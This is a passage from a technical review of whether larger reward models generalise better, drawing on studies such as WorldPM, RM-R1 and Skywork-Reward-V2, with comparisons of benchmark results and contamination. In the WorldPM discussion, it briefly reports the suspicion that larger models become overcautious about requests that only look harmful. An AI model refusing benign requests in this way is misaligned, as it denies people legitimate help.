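The formula also predicts the wrong quantity here, because the loss measures how well a model recognises which language model wrote a text. Of the two full-scale POLAR models, it would predict a loss 5.6% lower for the one with 7 billion parameters than for the one with 1.8 billion. But Dou and colleagues found that the two performed similarly on human preferences. Both scored 85.5% on creative writing, and on science and technology questions the 7B model scored 81.0% and the 1.8B model 79.8%.

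The 7B model had advantages besides its size that should have helped it in the comparison. It was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens of the first task, compared with 0.94 trillion for the smaller model, and its base model had also seen more text. Yet its pairwise accuracy was not visibly higher, even though the pretraining loss followed a smooth scaling law. Policies trained against the 7B model did perform better, so the preference tests may have missed a real difference.

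### WorldPM: three sizes on twelve new tests

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed sweep on new preference data. It covers Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, each trained for one pass over about 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Each pair consists of two replies to the same question, and the preferred reply is the one with more net votes from users. A reply accepted by the person who asked the question gets one extra vote.

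None of the 12 test sets comes from StackExchange, so all of them are new preference data. They fall into three groups:

| Group | Test sets | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | RM-Bench chat, OffsetBias, LLMBar | The rejected response has a planted error, or reads well but is off the point or incomplete |
| Objective | MMLU-Pro and GPQA (exam questions), MATH, MBPP-Plus and HumanEvalPack (code), IFEval (following instructions) | A check against the correct answer |
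| Subjective | Chatbot Arena votes, HelpSteer2, RMB helpfulness | The opinion of the public, trained annotators or GPT-4 |

The measure is Bradley-Terry loss, not accuracy.

Loss on the adversarial sets fell at all three model sizes, roughly as a power law in the number of pairs seen in training. Larger models had lower loss, but even the 1.5B model learned to give lower scores to fluent but faulty answers.

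Training did not improve the 1.5B model on any of the six objective sets. The 7B model improved slightly on MBPP-Plus and IFEval, but its loss rose on harder sets such as GPQA and HumanEvalPack. The 72B model improved on all six. Wang and colleagues call this emergence, the appearance of an ability only above a certain scale. Because the experiment included no model between 7B and 72B, it can't show whether the ability appears at a threshold or improves gradually. The 7B model's higher loss on the harder sets could mean that it ranked more pairs wrongly or only that its scores spread out.

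On the subjective sets, every model's loss levelled off early or rose as training data increased. The 1.5B model differed clearly from the other two, but the 7B and 72B models differed little from each other. Taken at face value, this means that a tenfold increase in parameters did not improve predictions of people's opinions.

### What style explains

Much of that last result depends on how the annotators felt about length and formatting. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues measured four features of each response: its length in tokens and its numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. They then combined the reward model's score difference D with the style differences Z:

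R = αD + βZ

and chose the weights α and β that best predicted the labels in the test set.

Suppose a reward model scores a 100-token answer 0.4 higher than a 300-token one, but the annotator chose the long answer. The relative difference in length is (100 − 300)/(100 + 300), or −0.5. If the preference for length among annotators on this test set gives a β of 2, and α is 1, then R = 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, and the combined score picks the long answer, as the annotator did. The correction adds the annotators' style preferences to the score, so the comparison between reward models measures how well they evaluate everything else.

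With this correction, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on Chatbot Arena and HelpSteer2, though still slightly worse on GPT-4's labels. The correction made little difference on HelpSteer2, whose annotators worked under strict quality control. It made a large difference on Chatbot Arena's public votes and GPT-4's labels, and the difference grew with model size and training data. More training data still did not improve results on the subjective sets, and Wang and colleagues do not explain why.

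The larger models lost more from a mismatch in style because they relied less on style. On held-out StackExchange pairs, the models' choices correlated more strongly with length than the users' votes did, but this gap shrank as models grew and saw more data. Early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where the longer reply was preferred and 57% on the rest. Nearly all the later improvement came from the second group. Preferring the longer reply is easy to learn and works for most of the training pairs, but a model needs more capacity or more data to learn the exceptions.

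The same effect appeared when the reward models had to choose the best of 256 responses from a Qwen2.5-7B chat model. The 72B reward model chose shorter responses than the 7B reward model did. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark whose AI judge has instructions to value concision, the 72B model's choices were clearly better. On AlpacaEval, whose judge has no such instruction, the two models' choices scored similarly until the researchers corrected for length.

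However, the weights used for style correction come from the test set's labels, which a developer who trains a policy on the raw reward doesn't have. The corrected result measures how well a model judges content, while the uncorrected result is closer to measuring how well its raw scores agree with the annotators.

### The effect of the source at a fixed size

Before the main sweep, Wang and colleagues trained the 7B model three times, each time on 800,000 pairs from a different website, to decide which website to use.

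| Test | Quora | Reddit | StackExchange | StackExchange, mathematics only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE human votes | 60.2 | 55.1 | 62.8 | 62.9 |
| PPE correctness | 57.7 | 59.4 | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| RMB | 66.1 | 59.5 | 76.7 | 75.0 |
| RewardBench | 69.0 | 77.0 | 84.4 | 83.3 |
| RM-Bench | 60.9 | 60.7 | 72.5 | 75.0 |

StackExchange pairs averaged 71.7% over the five tests, about nine points more than Quora or Reddit pairs. Topic mattered far less than the website. Pairs from the mathematics board alone did about as well as pairs from all of StackExchange, even on general conversation.

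Removing the Quora pairs where an existing 72B reward model disagreed with the votes improved results on every benchmark. For StackExchange pairs, the same filter noticeably improved only PPE correctness. Vote quality is therefore a likely reason for the gap between the websites.

### 7B against 72B after ordinary fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned ordinary Qwen2.5 models on smaller public datasets, without the StackExchange stage, as a baseline for their own method. These baselines are useful for comparing model sizes because the results are accuracies and the setting is closer to common practice, since few developers have 15 million pairs.

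After training on HelpSteer2, which has about 7,000 pairs, the two sizes compare as follows:

| Test | 7B, style-corrected | 72B, style-corrected | 7B, uncorrected | 72B, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE-MMLU (exam questions) | 63.6 | 70.2 | 63.2 | 70.0 |
| RewardBench reasoning | 88.0 | 96.7 | 81.6 | 96.6 |
| RM-Bench chat | 78.3 | 81.0 | 51.9 | 77.5 |
| PPE-MATH | 71.0 | 69.9 | 70.8 | 69.7 |
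| PPE-MBPP (code) | 72.2 | 70.5 | 67.1 | 70.2 |
| RMB harmlessness | 72.7 | 69.4 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| Mean of all 18 tests | 75.8 | 78.0 | 70.5 | 75.9 |

With style correction, the 72B model did better on 14 of the 18 tests, worse on three and the same on one. It gained 6.7 points on exam questions but lost 1.7 on code, 3.3 on harmlessness and about one on PPE-MATH. Without the correction, it gained on code and harmlessness but still lost about one point on PPE-MATH.

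On average across the tests, ten times the parameters added 5.4 points without style correction but only 2.2 with it. Correcting for four simple features of style therefore removed about 60% of the larger model's advantage. The gap shrank most on RM-Bench chat, from 26 points to three, which is less than the standard error of a test with 129 pairs. After so little training, the 7B model's main weakness was its sensitivity to style, which a developer could try to fix without using a larger model.

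The other two datasets lead to a similar picture:

| Fine-tuning data | Approximate pairs | Mean gain from 7B to 72B, style-corrected | Mean gain, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 2.2 points | 5.4 points |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 2.9 points | 4.8 points |
| RLHFlow (a public collection) | 800,000 | 3.4 points | 4.7 points |

With style correction, the benefit of model size grows with dataset size, which is expected if a large model needs many training pairs to make use of its existing knowledge. Without correction, the benefit shrinks slightly, perhaps because more data also makes the small model less sensitive to style. The datasets differ in content as well as size, so neither trend can be confidently attributed to the amount of data.

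The results for HelpSteer2 after the StackExchange stage support the first explanation. Once both models had trained on the 15 million forum pairs, the 72B model beat the 7B model on PPE-MBPP (78.8% against 73.6%) and PPE-MATH (77.2% against 71.6%), reversing its earlier losses. The larger model evidently had the ability to judge these answers, but 7,000 pairs had been too few to elicit it.

The exception is harmlessness, where the 72B model scored lower than the 7B model in five of the six RMB comparisons without the StackExchange stage. With that stage, it still scored lower on HelpSteer2 (70.3% against 74.0%). In the main sweep, loss on the harmlessness test fell with training for the 1.5B model, levelled off for the 7B model and rose for the 72B model. Wang and colleagues suspect that larger models become too cautious about requests that only look harmful, such as questions about weapons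 in a video game. If they are right, the larger model's scores reflect a different criterion from the one behind the labels, and increasing its size further would not help.

More training data could also make up for smaller size. RLHFlow has roughly a hundred times as many pairs as HelpSteer2, and the 7B model trained on it averaged 78.6% with style correction, compared with 78.0% for the 72B model trained on HelpSteer2. Without style correction, the 72B model was ahead, 75.9% to 74.8%.

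### Reasoning reward models and lines through three points

The reward models discussed so far give a score in a single pass. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied generative reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The model starts by writing a list of weighted criteria if it is judging a conversation, or by solving the problem itself if the task is mathematics or coding.

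Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 chat models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters in two stages. The models first learned to imitate about 8,700 examples of reasoning from stronger commercial models. Reinforcement learning on 64,000 pairs then gave them a reward of 1 when their verdict matched the label and −1 when it didn't. Chen and colleagues also applied the second stage alone to models of the same three sizes that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate its reasoning model R1.

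| Base models | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 chat models | 73.9 | 77.8 | 81.2 |
| DeepSeek's distilled models | 69.2 | 79.6 | 81.5 |

The Qwen series improved with size on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, by an average of 3.3 points per doubling across the three, a steeper slope than in any of the sweeps above. Most of the gain on RM-Bench came from problems with checkable answers. From 7B to 32B, accuracy rose by 13 points on mathematics and 12 on code, but by only one on safety, where the 7B model already scored 92.6%. Accuracy on chat rose by nine points up to 14B and then stopped rising.

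Model size and written reasoning may reinforce each other here. A larger model solves more of the problems itself and can then check the responses against its own solutions. Longer reasoning also helped at a fixed size. Accuracy improved when Chen and colleagues raised the 14B model's token limit in steps from 512 to 8,192.

They then plotted the percentage improvement that training brought at each of the three Qwen sizes, drew a straight line through the points and extended it to 3B and 72B. In their view the results "strongly support a scaling law". Three points can't carry that much weight, as a similar exercise with the final scores shows:

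| Line fitted to the Qwen scores | Largest miss at 7B, 14B or 32B | Forecast for 3B | Forecast for 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the logarithm of size | 0.4 points | 70.1% | 85.3% |
| Against size itself | 1.2 points | 73.7% | 92.4% |

Both lines pass close to all three data points, but their forecasts for the 72B model differ by seven percentage points. Even if a logarithmic curve is the right kind, the 95% prediction interval for the 72B model from three data points is about 74% to 96%, and the 7B model is already at the lower end of that range.

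Another check is to predict the 32B score from the two smaller models in each series. A line fitted against the logarithm of size gives 82.5% for the Qwen model, close to its actual 81.2%, but 92.0% for the DeepSeek model, which scored 81.5%. A line fitted against size itself gives 106% for the DeepSeek model.

Size probably doesn't explain all of the steep rise between DeepSeek's 7B and 14B models. DeepSeek built its 7B model from a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics, and its 14B and 32B models from general-purpose versions. The reward model based on the 7B version scored 83.9% on the mathematics section of RM-Bench, 17 points more than the Qwen chat model of the same size, but only 55.1% on RMB, 11 points less.

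In two other model families in Chen and colleagues' tables, the improvement with size stops. One is Meta's Llama 3.1 chat models, which acted as judges without any reward training. They scored 70.4% on RewardBench at 8B, 84.0% at 70B and 84.1% at 405B. A line through the first two scores, plotted against the logarithm of model size, would predict 95% at 405B. The 405B model did better than the 70B model on hard chat and slightly better on reasoning, but scored five points lower on safety, which cancelled the gains.

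The other family is InternLM2, whose developers trained reward models of 7 and 20 billion parameters on over 2.4 million preference pairs. The 20B model scored 2.6 points higher than the 7B model on RewardBench and 1.2 higher on RM-Bench but 4.2 lower on RMB, so its average was slightly lower, at 73.6% compared with 73.9%. A developer who tested only on RewardBench would have concluded that the larger model generalised better.

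### What changes along with size

On a common scale, the slopes range from slightly negative to more than three points per doubling:

| Reward models | Test | Points per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 160M to 13B | Same-source summaries | 1.8 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 1.3B and 6.7B | News summaries | 1.7 |
| Web-assisted answers, up to 175B | Same-source answers | 0.4 |
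| Qwen2.5 on HelpSteer2, 7B and 72B | 18 new tests, uncorrected | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 on HelpSteer2, 7B and 72B | 18 new tests, style-corrected | 0.6 |
| RM-R1 from Qwen2.5, 7B to 32B | Three benchmarks | 3.3 |
| InternLM2, 7B and 20B | Three benchmarks | −0.2 |

A point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on another, so the table can't be used to rank the families. It does show that no single slope applies to reward models in general. The Qwen2.5 family alone has slopes of 0.6, 1.6 and 3.3, depending on the training method, the tests and the treatment of style.

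Comparing models within one family removes many of the differences that could be confused with the effect of size. The models share a developer, a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and most design choices, and a good sweep also uses the same preference pairs and loss for every model. The sweep then measures the effect of choosing a larger member of the family, which is what a developer who has already settled on that family needs to know. This isn't quite the effect of adding parameters, because other things also change from one member to the next.

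Models in the same family can differ in how much pretraining they receive. Dou and colleagues report that the 1.8B base model behind POLAR was pretrained on 2.5 trillion tokens and the 7B one on 4.0 trillion. If the larger reward model had been clearly more accurate, the extra text would have explained some of the difference. Distillation can also introduce differences, since a developer may train the small members of a family to imitate a larger one, or start them from different material, as DeepSeek did.

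The best learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, can also depend on size. Stiennon and colleagues tried at least seven learning rates for their reward models and chose one for the 6.7B model that was a third of the 1.3B model's. Chen and colleagues also lowered the rate as their models grew. Wang and colleagues used the same rate at all three sizes but checked it only at 7B, where rates from a third to about three times as high gave similar results. The rate could still have suited the 1.5B or the 72B model less well, and a poor fit at either size would change the slope.

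Chance also affects how well a reward model performs. Stiennon and colleagues found that their results varied with the order of the training pairs and the random starting weights of the scoring layer, so they trained each reward model with three to ten random seeds and kept the one that did best on development data. If an experiment trains only one model per size, a chance difference between a 7B and a 72B model can be mistaken for an effect of scale.

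The point at which training stops can have a similar effect. In the WorldPM sweep, the 72B model's training loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, more than four-fifths of the way through the data. A sweep that stopped at 10 million pairs would have missed this drop, which Wang and colleagues interpret as the model learning a more general representation of preferences.

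## Comparisons across reward models from different families

A developer choosing between families has to compare reward models that differ in much more than size. The base models differ in pretraining data, post-training and design, and released reward models usually differ in preference data too. A correlation between size and accuracy across such models therefore combines the effect of extra parameters with the effects of other differences that tend to accompany size.

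### Forty base models, one small dataset

Ahrabian and colleagues trained all 40 of their base models on the same preference data, HelpSteer2, and tested them on RewardBench. They trained with both the usual Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs and regression. In regression, the reward model learned to predict ratings of each response for qualities such as correctness, coherence and verbosity, and its score was a weighted sum of those predictions. They tuned the learning rate separately for each model, which most size sweeps don't do.

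At least half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024 used a Llama 3 model as their base. To see whether this was a good default, Ahrabian and colleagues sorted their models into three size groups and compared the others in each group with its Llama model. The best scores were:

| Size group | Llama model | Bradley-Terry: Llama, then best | Regression: Llama, then best |
|---|---|---|---|
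| Under 3B | Llama-3.2-1B | 55.6, 69.9 (Gemma-2-2B) | 67.8, 78.6 (Qwen2.5-1.5B) |
| 3B to 6B | Llama-3.2-3B | 56.9, 70.5 (Qwen2.5-3B) | 77.7, 80.8 (Qwen2.5-3B) |
| 6B and over | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7, 76.1 (Qwen2.5-7B) | 83.2, 88.1 (Gemma-2-9B) |

Changing the base model raises scores by 3 to 14 percentage points. Ahrabian and colleagues describe these as gains at controlled size, but in the 14-point case the Gemma model has 2.6 billion parameters and the Llama model only 1.2 billion. The middle row is a cleaner comparison. Qwen2.5-3B is slightly smaller than Llama-3.2-3B but scores 13.6 points higher with the Bradley-Terry loss, whereas moving from Qwen2.5-3B to Qwen2.5-7B adds only 5.6 points. With regression, changing the family adds 3.1 points and changing the size adds 5.7.

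Size did help within families. The 40 base models include ten series with more than one size, and with regression, nine of them scored higher at each larger size. The exception was Microsoft's Phi-3, whose 7.4B model scored 6.5 points below its 3.8B model.

Across all 40 models, the published regression scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with parameter count, where 1 would mean that the points lie on a rising straight line. Size is therefore nearly as good a predictor as the best standard benchmarks, which reached 0.8 or more. The most consistent of these was ANLI, which tests logical inference with questions that people wrote to fool language models.

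With the Bradley-Terry loss, the correlation with size is only 0.29, just short of statistical significance. That probably reflects noisy training more than a lack of effect. Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting and instability with this loss, and their largest base model, Falcon3-10B, scored 85.9 with regression but 57.7 with Bradley-Terry.

The correlation of 0.77 also depends heavily on the small models. It falls to 0.64 among the 21 base models with at least 6 billion parameters, and to about 0.4 among the 17 with between 7 and 9 billion, which is not significant for so few models. The correlation could fall this way even if the effect of an extra parameter stayed the same, because the models in the last group hardly differ in size but still differ in everything else. Their scores range from 72.4 to 86.5. A developer whose hardware can run a model of about 8B has to choose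 from a group like this.

### Forecasting the score

Ahrabian and colleagues also combined several measures into one forecast using an elastic net, a form of regression whose penalty can reduce the weights of less useful inputs to zero. Five inputs kept a non-zero weight: two coding benchmarks (MBPP+ and HumanEval+), a toxicity benchmark (ToxiGen), an instruction-following benchmark (IFEval) and the number of parameters. The forecast identified the top models better than any single benchmark, with an average overlap 18% higher for the top five to ten. Choosing the five largest models would have found two of the best five.

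On average, the forecast missed the true score by 3.2 points. Two simpler forecasts, worked out from the same published scores, help to put that in context:

| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| The mean score, for every model | 6.5 points |
| A line against the logarithm of parameter count | 3.8 points |
| Parameter count and four benchmarks | 3.2 points |
| The same five inputs plus estimates of pretraining data | 1.7 points |

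Parameter count alone removes most of the error that the five inputs remove together. The larger improvement comes from the pretraining data. Developers rarely disclose this data, so Ahrabian and colleagues took a million documents from five kinds of source, including books, Wikipedia and computer code, and measured the probability each base model assigned to the text. A higher probability suggests that the model was pretrained on similar text.

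These estimates may work partly as a family label. Where models in a family had trained on the same amount of data, Ahrabian and colleagues calculated the estimates for the largest model and reused them for the others. A regression with a family label and a parameter count can give each family its own starting level and then add the effect of size. This is sensible, since scores rose regularly with size within families. But ten inputs are a lot for 40 models, and the paper does not specify whether the 1.7 comes from models left out of the fit. If it doesn't, part of the improvement comes automatically from adding inputs.

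Neither size nor pretraining data can explain differences between reward models that start from the same pretrained weights. Ahrabian and colleagues compared six versions of Llama-3.1-8B, again using regression:

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 72.9 |
| Tulu 3, after supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 84.2 |
| Tulu 3, after further training on preferences | 81.6 |
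| Tulu 3, after final reinforcement learning | 80.2 |
| Hermes 3 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 83.2 |

Scores differ by up to 11.3 points between models with the same parameter count. The line through all 40 models rises by 5.3 points per doubling in size, so supervised fine-tuning raised the score by slightly more than the line predicts for a model four times as large. Most of the improvement came from the hard chat and safety sections. The pretrained model already scored 93.9 on ordinary chat.

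### Controlled runs up to 70 billion parameters

HelpSteer2 is a small dataset, and the base models above stop at 10.3 billion parameters. Malik and colleagues went further on both counts. They trained 120 reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss, varying the base model, the data, the learning rate and the number of passes, and tested them on RewardBench 2. One dataset, from the Tulu project, has 270,000 pairs with labels from GPT-4o. The other, from the Chinese company Skywork, has 80,000 pairs selected from public collections. The best result for each combination was:

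| Base model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Tulu 70B, supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 | – | 72.2 |
| Llama 70B Instruct | – | – | 76.1 |

With both datasets, going from 8B to 70B added 3.3 points for Llama and 4.0 for Tulu, or just over one point per doubling. Replacing Tulu 8B with Llama 8B Instruct, which has the same parameter count and pretraining, added 4.6 points. Adding the Skywork data to the Tulu data raised the Qwen 7B model's score by 9.6 points, putting it ahead of Tulu 70B.

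The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 70B models. Each figure is the best of several runs, and Malik and colleagues tried many settings at 8B but only a selection of the most promising ones at 70B. Because results are noisy, trying more settings tends to produce a higher best score.

The averages also hide a split between kinds of question:

| Section of RewardBench 2 | Llama Instruct, 8B to 70B | Tulu, 8B to 70B |
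|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | +7.0 | +7.5 |
| Mathematics | +8.2 | +9.9 |
| Questions with several right answers | +11.9 | +22.5 |
| Safety | −1.2 | −2.9 |
| Precise instructions | −2.5 | −1.9 |
| Keeping to the question | −4.2 | −11.1 |

The larger models did better on tasks that call for knowledge or calculation, but did no better, and sometimes worse, on other tasks. Their drops in following precise instructions are within the noise for a section with 160 prompts, but the 11-point drop in keeping to the question is far too large to be noise. WorldPM showed a similar split, with clear gains on checkable answers and losses on harmlessness. Even in mathematics, model family can matter more than size, since the Qwen 7B model scored 71.6, higher than both 70B models.

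These runs support Ahrabian and colleagues' finding that a pretrained model is the worst starting point, but not their finding that scores decline in the stages after supervised fine-tuning. The pretrained Llama 8B scored 64.9, while the three stages of Tulu 3 scored 68.2, 68.7 and 68.7. The two experiments used different losses, datasets and benchmarks, so the decline may be specific to one set-up.

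### Small models with better data

The most striking cases of small reward models outperforming large ones come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Liu and colleagues collected 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. Human annotators, with access to search engines and other tools, checked a small part of the data. Language models then labelled further pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples, and reward models trained on the earlier labels helped to filter the rest. Liu and colleagues trained seven reward models on the resulting data and tested them on seven benchmarks: RewardBench, RewardBench 2, the two halves of PPE, RMB, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which has pairs of answers to difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

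| Reward model | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| V2, Qwen3: 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B | 70.9, 75.2, 77.8, 79.3 |
| V2, Llama 3: 1B, 3B, 8B | 72.3, 77.1, 85.8 |
| First Skywork series: Llama 8B, Gemma 27B | 69.1, 71.2 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 70B | 73.8 |

The 1.7B model has a higher average score than INF-ORM, the best of the earlier open reward models, with about a fortieth of the parameters. However, it scores lower on RewardBench (90.3 against 95.1) and RewardBench 2 (68.3 against 76.5). On RM-Bench, even the 0.6B model scores higher than Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward (74.4 against 69.5).

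Within both V2 series, every increase in model size still raised the average score. The data changed between the generations, and its quality seems to have mattered more than its quantity. In a preliminary run, an 8B model overtook the best earlier 70B model after training on about 290,000 of the curated pairs. When Liu and colleagues instead added 12 million uncurated pairs, the model did not improve.

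A fairer comparison for INF-ORM is Skywork's first 8B model. Both start from Llama 3.1 Instruct models, and *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that their training data share a common origin. INF-ORM, the 70B model, leads by 4.7 points, or 1.5 per doubling of model size, which is close to what Malik and colleagues found in their controlled runs.

*CodeScaler* (2026) reports a smaller version of the same pattern in reward models for code. Accuracy on RM-Bench rises from 78.8% at 1.7B to 82.9% at 4B and 84.1% at 8B, and the 4B model beats an 8B Skywork model, which scored 81.5%. But the 4B model did slightly worse than the Skywork model at picking the best of eight programs.

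Smaller models sometimes win within a single developer's range too, as the 7B InternLM2 model narrowly did. Chen and colleagues remark that Skywork's first 8B model also did better than its 27B one, but this case is weak. In the wider comparison by Liu and colleagues, the 27B model is ahead on six of the seven benchmarks. The 8B model does have an advantage on the normal and hard parts of RM-Bench, but it is built on Llama and the 27B model on Gemma. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) supplies the missing case, a 9B Gemma model trained on the same Skywork pairs:

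| Reward model | RM-Bench easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |

Tripling the size of the Gemma model changes each score by at most 1.3 points. On hard pairs, both Gemma models score about seven points below the Llama model. So the apparent drop in scores with size here is due to the difference between Gemma and Llama.

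### How pooling can reverse the sign

Pooling hid the effect of size in the invented families P and Q. A second invented example shows that pooling can also reverse the effect. An older series of reward models, with 8, 16 and 32 billion parameters, has accuracies of 66, 68 and 70%. A newer series has better training data but only 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters, and its accuracies are 72, 74 and 76%. In both series, each doubling of size adds two points. Yet the best-fitting line through all six models falls by 1.1 points per doubling, and the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of size is −0.54.

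The line fitted to the pooled models slopes downward because the newer models are, on average, three doublings smaller and six points more accurate. Subtracting each series' average size (in doublings) and average score from its own models before fitting the line leaves only the differences within each series, and the slope returns to two points per doubling.

In the scores that Liu and colleagues report, the rank correlation between size and average score is 0.85 among eight earlier open reward models of 8B to 70B, and 0.99 among the seven V2 models. Across all fifteen it is −0.19. Someone who saw only the pooled figure would conclude that size is useless or slightly harmful, although size predicts the order very well within each group.

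Pooling reward models across families can also exaggerate the effect of size. If the developers who can afford the largest models can also afford the best annotators, large reward models will have better training data, and the pooled correlation between size and generalisation will partly reflect data quality.

### Size and rank on the leaderboard

The Allen Institute for AI ranks released reward models on a public leaderboard, *reward-bench*. Malik and colleagues list the top 21 models on RewardBench 2, including several from mid-2025. The 8B Llama model from Skywork-Reward-V2 ranks first with a score of 84.1, followed by a 72B model at 82.1 and a 70B model at 80.5. Another 8B model scores 78.4, ahead of two other 70B models at 76.5 and 76.1.

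Sixteen of the 21 models have a parameter count in their names, and among these the rank correlation between size and score is 0.45, which is moderate but just short of statistical significance. This figure is probably too low, because a list of top models excludes the small models that did badly. The three smallest V2 models, with 0.6, 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, scored 61.3, 64.3 and 68.3 on RewardBench 2, too low for the list. Adding just those three raises the correlation to 0.67. A correlation calculated from the top of a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of how size relates to accuracy among reward models in general.

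*Skill-RM* (2026) compared reward models in June 2026 by their average score on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The leading 8B model still had the highest average, 85.6, among existing reward models with results on all three. The 32B version of RM-R1 that starts from DeepSeek's distilled model averaged 70.4. The lowest average, 64.1, was from another 8B model, which writes out criteria before judging.

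Many leaderboard entries are also closely related. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench had the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. Twenty such entries provide much less evidence than twenty independent experiments. An ordinary significance test assumes independence, so it will overstate how certain the correlation is.

### Tuning to the benchmark and contaminated test pairs

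Developers can see public benchmarks while building reward models, and may choose data and settings that raise scores on them. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own, which they had not tuned to either benchmark. They suggest that some developers had tuned to RewardBench. Liu and colleagues found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on newer benchmarks did not consistently improve. If developers tune their largest models more heavily to a benchmark, size will appear to help more on that benchmark than on new preference data.

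Contamination occurs when the test pairs, or close copies of them, are in the training data. The first version of Skywork's 80,000-pair dataset overlapped with RewardBench, and the company removed the overlapping pairs from the second. The RewardBench leaderboard's files include a list of contaminated models, which the Allen Institute for AI has had to extend.

The V2 data are not public, so Zhilin Wang (2025) looked for contamination indirectly in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. The 154 knowledge questions in JudgeBench end with an odd instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen answer five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters. This did not change the correct answers, so a reward model that judges content should score about as well as before.

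| Skywork reward model (all 8B) | Original questions | Instruction removed |
|---|---|---|
| V2 Llama, 40 million pairs | 80.5 | 66.9 |
| V2 Llama, 26 million pairs | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| V2 Qwen3, 26 million pairs | 69.5 | 63.6 |
| First series, Llama | 59.7 | 53.9 |

The model trained on 40 million pairs is an experimental version that also used many of the discarded pairs, with their labels reversed. It lost 13.6 points, while the others lost between 4.6 and 5.9. With 154 questions, each score has a standard error of three to four points, so the new order of the top two models is uncertain. The 13.6-point drop is harder to explain by chance. Wang regards it as a sign of overfitting to the benchmark's format, and possibly of contamination, but does not claim proof.

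Wang also raises the possibility that contamination arose from the combination of the Llama base model and the preference data. On the same 26 million pairs, the 8B Llama model averages 6.5 points more than the 8B Qwen3 model, although Qwen3 is the newer base. Llama has no such lead at about half that size, where the 3B Llama model scores 77.1 and the 4B Qwen3 model scores 77.8. Moving from these models to the 8B versions adds 8.7 points for Llama but only 1.5 for Qwen3. If Wang's suspicion is right, some of Llama's gain comes from exposure to the test questions, and even a comparison within one family, on identical preference data, would overstate the benefit of a larger model.

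## Reward models of equal size that generalise differently

When every reward model in an experiment starts from the same base model, parameter count can't explain differences in their accuracy. Starting from a different post-training stage changed one 8B model's RewardBench score by up to 11 points, and taking the preference pairs from a different website changed a 7B model's average by about nine. Gaps of about the same size can appear even when the starting weights and data are identical and only the way the reward model computes its score differs.

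### Explicit and implicit rewards

An explicit reward model is the usual kind, with a scoring layer. An implicit one is a by-product of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without first building a separate reward model. The implicit reward is

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where π is the trained language model, π_ref is the same model before training and β is a constant. If training doubles the probability of a response, its reward rises by 0.69β. Both kinds of reward model can minimise the same Bradley-Terry loss on the same pairs. The implicit one keeps its output layer, so it is slightly larger than the explicit one.

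Lin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models from three chat models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B) on each of three preference datasets. On held-out pairs, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons, so a developer with only those results would have had no reason to prefer either kind. On five other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons. Across five shifted settings, including one that changed only the prompts and one that changed only the response models, the implicit models' accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

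The gap also affected the policies. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds in which a Gemma 2B policy wrote new responses, a reward model labelled them and the policy trained on the labels. The policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

However, the implicit models made two passes over the data and the explicit ones made one, and their learning rates differed. These differences in training may account for some of the gap.

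### Why implicit rewards fail on paraphrases

Razin and colleagues show that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise correct responses without learning to generate them. This refutes the popular explanation that implicit reward models have a harder task because the same network both scores and generates responses, and writing a correct answer is often harder than recognising one. They prove that an implicit model can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If δ equals β, the factor is about 2.7, so a language model that writes a correct answer once in a million attempts could distinguish correct from incorrect responses perfectly while still writing a correct one at most about three times in a million.

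One experiment tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. Starting from a 1B model, the implicit reward model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3% of test pairs but could not generate a single correct route. The explicit model's accuracy on the test pairs was 98.0%.

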